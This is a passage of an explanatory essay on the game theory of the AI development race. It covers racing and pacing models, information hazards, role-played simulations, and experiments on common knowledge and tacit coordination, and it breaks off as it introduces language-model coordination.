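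### A bargain between possible winners

Contributors to online forums about AI risk have tried to apply a related idea, logical decision theory, to the AI race. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its reasoning will conclude wherever that reasoning occurs, including in a similar rival's mind.

In the forum argument, two chief executives each hope to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that will act on their own values. Each slows down now and resolves that, after winning, they will have their AI give the loser's values a share of the future. The share depends on how likely the loser had been to win and how likely the loser was to have kept to the same policy. The winner's AI would be able to work out whether the loser had really kept to it, so pretending would be pointless. An executive who raced and lost would get no share.

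This would make racing less attractive without anyone having to inspect a data centre today. It resembles a contract more than superrationality, because the promise of a share changes the payoffs. But each executive has to believe that the other is making the same promise, and critics on the forums asked why either would believe this. There may be one equilibrium in which both keep to the policy and another in which both race. An executive who expects no reward for slowing down will race, and that expectation is consistent with the theory.

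Other critics doubted that executives with long experience of hard bargaining would trust a competitor's clever argument for slowing down. Some people might also rather gamble on winning everything than share with an enemy. Supporters concede that the argument does not sway an executive who is sure their AI will be safe however fast they build it. The argument also depends on the winner being able to control a superintelligence, which is in doubt when companies race. One critic preferred licensing and compulsory outside testing, which do not depend on the winner having that control.

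There may be less need for such schemes if racing alone is worth less than 12. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good for a developer, even on selfish grounds, and that developers' talk of a race does not show that they are in one. If the true payoff is nearer 8, the companies are in the coordination game, and ordinary confidence in each other would be enough. However, companies that reason similarly may all overestimate the payoff from racing.

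### What people infer from their own choices

Many people may reason roughly as evidential decision theory recommends without having heard of it. Psychologists use the term social projection for the habit of expecting others to think and act as one does. Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, uses it to explain why many people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. In a theory he developed with Acevedo, players are unsure what others will do and treat their own choice as a clue. They expect others to cooperate if they themselves cooperate and to defect if they defect, and they pick the option with the higher expected payoff.

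The social theorist Jon Elster dismissed such thinking as magical because it has individuals believe that their own choices can influence what everyone else does. Krueger replies that the players need not believe this, only recognise that whatever they do is more likely to be what most people do. They also do not have to assume that others reason in the same way, so Krueger's theory does not need the endless chain of mutual reliance that Hofstadter required.

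According to Krueger, people project strongly onto members of their own group and much less onto outsiders. An experiment by Koch, Dorrough and colleagues fits this pattern. They recruited 583 members of 30 American social groups, such as Muslims, Democrats and the upper class. Each person played a prisoner's dilemma for money, once, with a member of each group, and knew nothing about the other player except one group membership. People expected more cooperation from groups they saw as similar to their own in social standing or in political outlook, and cooperated more with them. The result does not show whether they were treating their own choices as evidence or simply liked people who resembled them. (Whether people predict members of their own national culture more accurately is a separate question.)

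Other evidence suggests that people can predict well without having a choice of their own to consult. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) ran four one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in the reward for mutual cooperation. As the reward rose, cooperation increased from 23% to 60%. Evidential reasoning would produce this increase, because a higher reward lowers the probability of the other player making the same choice that is needed to justify cooperating. But so would goodwill that people abandon when it costs them too much. The players' forecasts closely matched the actual rates, and so did the forecasts of people who never played. Knowing the payoffs may therefore help prediction as much as resembling the players does.

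Projection also consistently leads people to overestimate how many others would choose as they would. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford students short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket wants to use a customer's filmed remarks in a commercial, and 66% of students said they would agree. Those who would agree estimated that 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse estimated that 57% would agree.

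The researchers then gave 80 students a real choice. An experimenter asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent," and 60% agreed. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%. Both groups thought most students would choose as they had.

Exactly half the students agreed to wear the "Repent" sign, and both those who agreed and those who refused overestimated how many others would choose as they did. For the "Eat at Joe's" sign, 70% agreed, but they guessed that only 61% would. The false consensus effect is therefore a gap between the estimates of people who choose differently, and an individual's estimate of how many others share their choice may be accurate or even too low. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* reports that this gap is reliable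 across 115 hypothesis tests and persists even when people receive accurate information about others.

A company can still reasonably learn something from its own choice. Suppose A doesn't know how common pacing is among companies like itself and considers every proportion from none to all equally likely. If A then treats its own choice as a sample of one, the probability that the next company will choose the same is 2/3, the break-even point in the prisoner's dilemma. But if A already knows the proportion, its own choice gives it no further information. Even among the students asked to wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign, two picked at random would have made the same choice only about 58% of the time.

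A developer with an unusually cautious staff will tend to overestimate how many of its rivals would pace, just as the students who refused to wear the sandwich board overestimated how many others would refuse. Ross and colleagues also found that these students drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than about someone who refused. Cautious developers could likewise attribute a rival's racing to recklessness, when the rival may have raced because it expected everyone else to.

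## Models and role-played simulations of the AI race

The payoffs in the pacing game are invented, and each company chooses only once. Economists have built fuller models in which companies develop AI over time, earn profits as they go and risk a disaster that would ruin them all. These models help show how much trust and openness a company needs before it will decide to slow down, and how dangerous AI has to be before expectations about rivals affect that decision.

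### Stopping in full view

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why AI companies keep racing even though the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both said they would favour a general slowdown. In their model, two companies advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

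While either company is still developing, a disaster may wipe out both companies' profits for good. The rate at which disasters occur during this period depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both companies have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

When a company's rival has already stopped, the company can raise its profit by some percentage by developing a little further, but it risks losing everything. It should stop once that risk is at least as high as the percentage gain. Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling as the earliest point at which this holds for a company that is level with its rival.

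They prove that neither company goes past the ceiling if each sees immediately when the other stops and it is common knowledge that both are rational. Suppose both have reached the ceiling. If A stops, B sees this and stops too, because further development is not worth the risk even against a rival that is standing still. A can therefore end the danger by stopping, and it does so because carrying on would leave it worse off even in the best case, where B stands still. With more companies, the last one still developing would stop, so the second-to-last can safely stop as well, and so on back to the first.

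Perfect observation and common knowledge of rationality limit the race, but the limit may still be dangerously high. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard grows exponentially as the technology advances. If the companies split the market evenly whatever they do, both stop after about 1.0 units of time, when the hazard is 0.3. If the more advanced company takes a larger share, they may continue until about 3.5, when the hazard is 0.8.

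### When news travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until B learns that A has stopped, A's technology stands still while B's keeps improving, and the danger continues.

In the main example, a company's own development raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard is constant at 1, and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. If both stop immediately, each gets 10 times what it currently earns in one unit of time. If both race forever, each can expect only 1.18 times that amount. A company that stops while its rival never does can expect 0.74 times that amount.

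Racing forever is an equilibrium here if news arrives at a rate below 1/15, which means an average delay of more than 15 units of time. While a company is racing, disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average, so at a rate of 1/15 the news has a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first. Even this small chance can justify stopping, because a company that stops loses 0.44 if its rival never hears the news and gains almost 9 if the rival hears it at once. With a lower hazard of 0.6, the longest average delay that rules out endless racing falls from 15 units to 7.

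When news is slow, racing and both stopping at once are both equilibria, and the companies' expectations determine which occurs. When news is faster than the threshold, every equilibrium ends the race eventually, but each company would like to stop last, because it would gain a small lead and know for certain that its rival had stopped. Each may therefore continue past the ceiling while waiting for the other to stop, although the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in news.

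### A rival that might never stop

So far both companies have been certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh now allow for a "crazy" type that never stops under any circumstances. Trust is the probability that a company gives to its rival being rational. (The rival need not be crazy in the ordinary sense, since a company that sincerely considered its AI harmless would also never stop.)

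Two rational companies could end the race by both stopping at a time they both expect, or one could stop first and rely on the other to follow. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the trust needed for each in the example above:

| Average delay before a rival hears of a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
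| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

With an average delay of 2 and trust below 8.7%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If trust is instead between 8.7% and 17.4%, the companies may stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17.4%, a company would rather stop first than race forever, so endless racing becomes less likely.

In this high-trust zone, the probability that two rational companies race forever is at most (threshold odds / actual odds)², where the odds are the probability that a rival is rational divided by the probability that it is not. If the actual odds are three times the threshold, this limit is one in nine. If they are only just above the threshold, the limit is close to 1 and the guarantee is weak.

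The table also shows that faster news makes it easier to stop first but harder to stop together. When trust is 8.3%, close to a case in the paper, and the average delay is 4, the companies can stop together. A could keep going until it heard that B had stopped, but disaster would often strike before the news came. If B is rational, A gets 10 by stopping on time and only 4.1 by waiting. If B never stops, A does 0.44 better by waiting. On average, A does better by stopping on time.

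If the delay falls to 2, waiting is worth 5.5 against a rational rival, so A and B both now prefer to wait for confirmation. Neither goes first, so no confirmation comes and they race until disaster strikes. In this example, faster detection prevents coordinated stopping once the average delay drops below about 2.3. Ending the race becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56, because a rational rival will then follow quickly enough to make going first worthwhile.

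The companies may do better to act on a shared expectation than to check it first, as in Rubinstein's email game. Here, the temptation to wait for confirmation causes the harm.

The percentages are weak evidence about real companies. They are low because, in the example, disaster is almost certain and a joint stop is extremely valuable. The pacing game, by comparison, required 67% confidence.

The results also depend on the assumptions that stopping is permanent and that it ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if companies could resume development, threats to do so might prolong the race or end it sooner. If the danger remained after everyone had stopped, a uniformly higher hazard could even lengthen the race, because companies that might be ruined anyway would have less to protect.

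### Keeping level with safety research

In the second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies choose any speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster is possible only while AI capabilities are ahead of safety research. Once they are ahead, pausing does not remove the danger until safety research catches up.

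Two companies that are level with each other and with safety research can pace by developing at speed *g*. If one is slightly ahead of the other, it can keep to that speed until its rival catches up, and then both pace.

α is the rate at which a company's own capabilities raise its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's capabilities lower that profit. The "effective hazard" is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety boundary as valuable as it is under the real, changing hazard. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs. The right-hand columns use α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2.

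| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the growth in profit that each company gives up when both pace instead of racing. If the hazard is smaller than this, both companies are better off racing. A company that races from a level start can never fall behind, so it can get at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. In that case, neither trust nor a threat to race forever if the other company stops pacing can make pacing worthwhile.

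The upper cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down alone. It is higher because the rival does not slow down in return. If the hazard exceeds this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if it is sure that its rival will keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the region between the cutoffs with an effective hazard of 0.9. In their example, a company is level with safety research and slightly ahead of its rival. If it races, it can expect 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit. If it slows down until the rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, it can expect 0.3396. In that case it has given up its lead for only a brief period of safety, and it would have done better to race from the start.

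But if the rival joins the leader in pacing once they are level, the same slowdown has a value of 0.370 under the model's formulas. If these are the only two possibilities, the leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least about 17% likely to join it.

Expectations decide the outcome only in this middle region. With an effective hazard of 0.4, the companies would race even if they trusted each other completely. At 1.1, racing forever would not be an equilibrium even if each expected the worst of the other. Evidence about how dangerous AI is can therefore move companies from one region to another, which reassurance about a rival's intentions cannot do. The original pacing game corresponds to the middle region, and the version in which racing alone yields a payoff of 12 corresponds to the low-hazard region.

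Faster safety research also favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies don't have to slow down as much. Greater patience about future profits also favours pacing. But if the hazard increases steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how fast that research advances.

Companies may also delay pacing until it is too late. If AI is far beyond what safety research can handle, waiting for the research to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's discount rate of 3, two tied companies will wait only if safety research can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise they race, even though both would have paced if they had started earlier.

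### The deployment lag

Fudenberg and Koh have so far assumed that the companies see each other's progress as it happens. They next suppose that each company keeps a new model hidden for a fixed time before releasing it. Each company paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing, and races forever if it discovers that its rival has not been pacing.

A longer lag gives a cheating company more time to build a lead before its rival can react. For a constant hazard and the same values as before, the paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

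| Hazard | Longest deployment lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

With a hazard of 0.9, a company that cheats for 0.61 units of time gains a lead that its rival can never close if both race from then on. This lead makes its profit about 36% higher than if the rival were level, which just offsets the loss from the race that follows. With a hazard of 0.6, the companies have less to fear from a race, so even a short lag makes cheating worthwhile.

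High danger does not guarantee pacing when there is a lag. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium here, under which joint racing remains possible at every level of danger. If two companies are exactly level and one is sure to race, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down.

They conclude that companies may benefit from committing themselves to reveal internal progress before release, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR. (How far internal models really run ahead of public ones is a separate question.)

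This view of openness is more favourable than the one in *Racing to Ruin* because each company is sure its rival is rational, so faster news only makes cheating less profitable. When companies have serious doubts about each other, news can also tempt them to wait and see. Openness may therefore be most reliable between companies that already have some trust in each other.

### Information that backfires or fails

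What a company learns about its rival also matters. A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggested that a race could be more dangerous when the competitors knew one another's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) builds on that model to study two developers who must divide their effort between safety and performance.

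Emery and colleagues found that developers compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race, because extra speed is unlikely to change who wins. Developers who discover they are close may cut corners on safety to get ahead.

The result depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the 2016 model, the developer with the slightest advantage in performance was certain to win, and only the winner's technology could cause a disaster. When Emery and colleagues allowed luck to play a larger part, public knowledge of capabilities was often safer than private knowledge. They cite the Manhattan Project as an example of how ignorance can be dangerous, because uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason the United States put speed ahead of safety.

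Their result complicates the case for revealing internal progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies need to know whether a rival is pacing, and they learn this by observing its capabilities. Disclosing those capabilities could reassure a company that its rival has slowed down, but also alert it that the rival is only just behind. If a small lead is likely to settle the race, it might be better for an evaluator to confirm that both companies are keeping to an agreed speed without publishing how advanced they are.

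Companies may also distrust information about danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, considers two developers with private warning systems. Each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. A developer that receives a warning from its rival may suspect the rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

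In this model, two developers can get stuck with thresholds for action that are too high because each fears losing its place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce a joint response. A developer that discloses only its most alarming evidence can make the problem worse by undermining trust in any evidence they share.

Warnings are most credible to a rival that can almost verify the evidence itself. Similar companies therefore have an advantage, whether or not they like each other or make the same choices, because a developer that has built comparable models and run comparable tests is harder to mislead. But it is also likely to be close behind in the race, which is when Emery and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities could be most harmful.

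Even if everyone agrees about the danger, they may still race. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each want to be first to build AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. Each can develop it at normal or accelerated speed. If either accelerates, both bear the added risk.

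Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 70%. Accelerating is therefore worth an extra 16 on average, before counting the risk. If the expected harm from the risk is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is 20, they are in a coordination game, in which both could hold back.

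In the RAND model, the confidence needed to hold back equals the benefit of accelerating divided by the cost of the risk. Here it is 16/20, or 80%. If the cost were 32, 50% would be enough. A greater danger first makes restraint possible and then reduces the trust it requires.

Abraham and colleagues call for common knowledge of the risks, along with ways of verifying what each country is doing. Their model assumes that both countries already have the same information and judge the risks the same way, so it cannot show how that common knowledge would come about. In the coordination game, as in the pacing game, agreeing about the payoffs is not enough, so the countries also need verification.

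### More companies and uncertain dangers

Most of these models have only two players. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for the ceiling works with more, but it relies on every player seeing immediately when another stops. Other evidence suggests that adding players makes matters worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

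The assumption that companies know the hazard may be a more serious problem. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, as in the example above, but A estimates the effective hazard at 0.4 and B at 0.9. A races because it thinks the danger is too small to justify pacing. If B knows this and the two are level, B's best response is to race too, as it would be against the type that never stops, even though B's own estimate would have allowed both to pace.

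If each company had its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the hazard, only one outcome might be possible in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, as in van Damme and Carlsson's game.

People may not respond to the level of danger as the models predict. In an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a private risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

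The researchers did not find the difference they had predicted between risk levels, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not explain their choices either. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind mattered more. But the risk in this game fell on whoever won the race, so the game may be a poor guide to how people would treat a disaster that hit everybody.

Replacing the participants with AI does not solve the problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game used more extreme strategies than people did. The game lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, so even human players have little time to build reputations.

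### Playing out the race

Formal models usually treat a company or country as a single decision-maker. Role-played simulations relax this assumption, because small teams have to argue over what to do. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

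Players form four teams. Two represent governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two political actions and divides its research effort among different kinds of AI. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some of their own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game is meant to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

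Most sessions had between 8 and 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Four of the groups came from AI companies.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity did not comply. Company teams often emphasised safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. The best outcomes depended on recognising the problem early, building trust over several simulated years and agreeing on rigorous verification.

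Alliances formed more easily within countries than between them. Players representing China and a Chinese company often spent most of their turns planning together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and not told them to cooperate. Their cooperation may reflect what players believed about China more than how Chinese companies behave.

The games also suggest that a country does not reliably act as a single actor. American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements, though they also found that players had trouble switching between the two parties. A rival that correctly predicts what today's leaders will do may still be wrong about their successors.

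These lessons come from experience, not measurement. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on reports to clients and on memory. Many players came from circles already concerned about AI risk, including five groups at effective altruism conferences.

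In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew the arguments for caution well. The players were not risking their own lives or companies, and the rules rewarded them for meeting their team's victory conditions. Several teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, so if one team had held back, its rivals would have had no later turn in which to reciprocate.

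## Experiments on common knowledge and unspoken coordination

The email game predicts that two rivals who both know about a danger will never act together on it unless the danger is common knowledge, however many messages confirm it. Most people find this hard to believe, and Rubinstein's argument assumes ideal reasoners. Psychologists and economists have tested how ordinary people behave by paying them to coordinate without talking.

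### The butcher and the baker

In 2014 the psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published four experiments on a stag hunt, the same kind of game as the pacing game. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports 1,033 participants in total. Each participant played a butcher or a baker in an online market and could work alone for a small, certain profit. On some days the two could earn more by working together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns, but only if both chose to.

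The researchers varied what the players knew about each other. With private knowledge, a player learned that working together would pay more, but not whether the partner had heard. With the first of two kinds of shared knowledge, the player also knew that the partner had heard. With the second, the player knew this and also knew that the partner knew the player had heard. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker broadcast the news to the whole market.

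Thomas reported in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* that about 15% of people tried to work together with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. Changing the payoffs or the number of players had little effect on the 15% figure. Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports about 10% for private knowledge.

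If company A expected its rival to behave like these participants, only the loudspeaker would give A the two-thirds confidence it needs to pace in the pacing game.

Shared knowledge may also leave more people stranded than ignorance does. If two players choose independently and each tries to work together half the time, then in half of all pairs one of them tries alone. At 15% or 85%, this happens in only about a quarter of pairs. (In the experiment the two partners sometimes had different information, so the true rates would differ somewhat.)

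Members of the group have since looked for the same effect elsewhere. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019) gives everyday examples of the coordination problem, such as keeping to opposite sides of a stairway or turning out together to protest against a regime. Bolander and colleagues, reviewing this line of work, add two findings that fit the theory less well. People have trouble telling one level of shared knowledge from another, and in the market game their attempts to coordinate did not follow the payoffs, which in theory should matter a great deal because they determine how confident a player needs to be.

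### Does an announcement make people think about beliefs?

The loudspeaker might have worked without anyone reasoning about what the others knew, just as corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without having beliefs about one another. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people directly what the characters in a story could know.

In the first of their two studies, 60 people read stories such as one about Edward and Sally, who share a garden. In the public version, a car crashes in front of them while they are talking there. In a one-sided version, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate and learns that Edward saw it, but Edward does not know that she knows. Participants rated how certain they were, on a scale up to 100, that Edward held various beliefs.

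For the public crash, the average rating was 88 for Edward knowing about the crash. It fell to 76 for a belief with two further layers ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), but only to 74 for four layers and 73 for six. The researchers also showed people an 18-layer sentence, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. In the public version, 63% thought he would be, as did 23% in the one-sided version, where the right answer was no.

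The second study, with 57 participants, used cartoons instead of stories. The cartoons showed two security guards who see a student spill coffee. When the guards could see each other watching, 90% of participants accepted the 18-layer belief. When each guard watched from a separate hiding place, 18% still accepted it.

People therefore do infer endless layers of belief from an openly witnessed event, but a minority infer them even when nothing public has happened. Even two of the three researchers credited a character with one layer too many while designing the second study, and the third caught the error only later.

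### Coffee before nine

Thomas and his colleagues told players exactly what their partners knew. Companies rarely have this information about each other, and must work out how much knowledge they share. Players must do the same in the Canteen Dilemma, a game that Bolander and colleagues designed.

Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart. Each knows only her own arrival time, so someone who arrives at 8:40 knows her colleague arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50. If both arrive before 9:00, they want to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices.

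Online players started with $10 and lost money each round. They stated how certain they were of making the same choice as their colleague, and lost more if they were confident and wrong. Players who stated the highest certainty lost 1 cent each if both went to the canteen and 2 cents each if both went to their offices. If one went to the canteen and the other to the office, each could lose as much as $9.21.

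At 8:50 the canteen is risky, because the colleague may be arriving at 9:00. A player who arrives at 8:40 can be sure that both are in time, but her colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and gone to the office to avoid that risk. That makes 8:40 risky too, which makes 8:30 risky, and so on back to the first bus. Each ten minutes earlier adds a level of shared knowledge that there is time for coffee, but no arrival time makes it common knowledge. Going to the office every day is the only plan that two players can both follow without ever missing each other, and it would have left each of them with $9.80 after ten rounds.

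Hardly anyone played this way. The researchers recruited 680 people online for up to 10 rounds, and two groups of 80 and 42 students at the Technical University of Denmark for up to 30 rounds. About 90% of players who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86% of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, nearly half the pairs missed each other.

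The online players kept an average of $2.36. More than half lost everything, and only 14% of pairs finished ten rounds with money left. Experience barely helped. After missing a colleague, online players went to the canteen a little less often, but they then missed colleagues at earlier arrival times instead.

Afterwards the researchers asked players what time would be safe for the canteen if the two players could agree on one beforehand. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly answered that no such time exists. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both players were in time, although some may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

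Another 12 students played a version with numbered cards and black and white stones. The experimenters read the rules aloud to everybody, and both players lost all their winnings so far after a mismatch. The students' choices followed much the same curve, so a liking for coffee does not explain the result. In interviews, most of them said that there was a number low enough to be safe, and only one doubted it from the start.

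Some of these players were acting rationally, given how everyone else behaved. Someone who arrived at 8:20 was right to go to the canteen, since her colleague almost certainly would too, and going to the office alone would have been ruinous. Someone who arrived at 8:50 would be wrong about half the time whatever she did, because her colleague had come either at 8:40, and was probably in the canteen, or at 9:00, and was almost certainly in the office. This may be why half the players still chose the canteen at 8:50 in the later rounds. They could have avoided this problem only by all switching to the office together, and they had no way to arrange that.

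### What this does to the email game's prediction

The email game's prediction fails as a forecast of behaviour. Rubinstein's ideal players never take the risk, but about half of Thomas's participants took it with one or two levels of knowledge about their partner, and nearly all of Bolander's did at 8:30. The canteen game gives more support to the argument behind the prediction. As the theory implies, no finite amount of shared knowledge made coordination safe, and the players lost out by assuming that it did.

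The two sets of results also look inconsistent, since Thomas's participants distinguished shared from common knowledge and Bolander's mostly did not. Bolander and colleagues attribute this to the instructions. People use the distinction when someone explains it to them, but often miss it when they have to deduce it. This matches the security guard results, in which most people correctly recognised a public event and some saw one that was not there.

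If AI developers are like these players, a joint public statement would change their expectations much more than the same assurances given privately. They might also mistake many hints and private conversations for a settled understanding. Acting on that belief would usually work while both developers had plenty of evidence, but would fail when one had barely enough.

The canteen game probably makes people bolder than the pacing game would, though. A mismatch hurts both players equally, so the office isn't a safe choice. A player who always states the highest certainty should therefore choose the canteen once she thinks her colleague is about 50% likely to be there. In the pacing game, a company needs to think its rival is 67% likely to pace before it does the same, because racing gives it at least 4 whatever its rival does. The butcher and the baker also had a safe option, so their more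 cautious choices are the better guide.

### Focal points and unequal payoffs

In these games everyone knew which joint outcome was best. Often several outcomes are equally good, and people need a focal point to choose between them. Schelling's evidence for focal points came from informal questions. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) reports a controlled comparison in which 88 people answered a list of open questions however they liked, and another 90 tried to match the answers of a partner they could not talk to.

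When people answered freely, the most common year was 1971, which only 8% named. Among those trying to match a partner, 61% named 1990. The share naming the rose as their flower increased from 35% to 67%, and the most common number changed from 7, named by 11%, to 1, named by 40%.

People who projected their own preferences onto their partners would have done badly here. The year that means most to someone is often the year of her birth, which doesn't help her match a stranger. The participants seem to have looked for an answer that would stand out to anyone, which takes some shared background but not similar tastes.

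Matching is harder when the players prefer different answers. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of players choose between two options labelled X and Y. Both players earned money if they chose the same label and nothing otherwise. In some versions, one player earned slightly more from matching on X and the other from matching on Y.

| What the two players earn if they match | Chance that they match |
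|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 47% |

With equal payoffs, about three-quarters of people chose X, apparently only because it comes first. A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to break this agreement. In all three versions with unequal payoffs, people matched less than half the time, which is worse than if they had tossed coins.

The reason players failed to coordinate changed with the difference in payoffs. When the difference was ten cents, most players chose the label that favoured their partner, so their choices didn't match. When it was $1 or $5, most chose the label that favoured themselves. Both players would always have earned more by choosing the same label, whichever it was. But the unequal payoffs gave them something besides the labels to consider, so "X comes first" was no longer the obvious answer.

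Competitors nearly always face unequal payoffs, since a limit that suits the leading AI developer may not suit those trying to catch up. The pacing game leaves out this difficulty because it has only one form of pacing, worth 10 to both companies. Real developers might all prefer pacing to racing and still fail to settle on the same version of it without communicating.

The experiment does not show that such rivals must fail, because X and Y are about as weak as focal points get, and far weaker than "no gas", Schelling's wartime example. Still, the result gives companies that want to coordinate without talking a reason to look for a limit that plainly favours none of them, though such a limit may not exist.

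### When the weakest contributor sets everyone's payoff

Safety can also depend on the least careful company. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied games with this structure in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, but all players prefer the equilibrium at 7, so they had no conflict of interest.

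In groups of 14 to 16 people, 31% chose an effort level of 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. The experimenters announced the lowest choice after each round, and by the tenth round 72% of people chose 1. Most pairs who stayed together reached 7 and remained there. People who changed partners every round had much less consistent results.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. If a player thinks each of the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is at least as good as choosing 1 when the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. A single partner therefore has to be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 14 independent partners has to be about 95% likely to do so.

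Pairs also benefit more from repetition, because one player can raise her effort and wait for her partner to follow, losing little if the partner soon does. In a group of 15, a single person who raises her effort usually leaves the minimum unchanged, so nobody else notices.

There are more than two frontier developers but far fewer than 14. With five players, the required figure is 84% for each of the other four. Like the fixed pairs, the developers meet the same rivals repeatedly. But they may not learn after each round how careful the least careful company was, and a newcomer could lower the minimum for all of them.

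### Coordination between language models

Companies increasingly take advice from language models, and rivals may consult the same ones. If the models tend to give the same answer to the same problem, companies that follow their advice could make matching choices without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on the kind of matching problem that Mehta and her colleagues had given to people.

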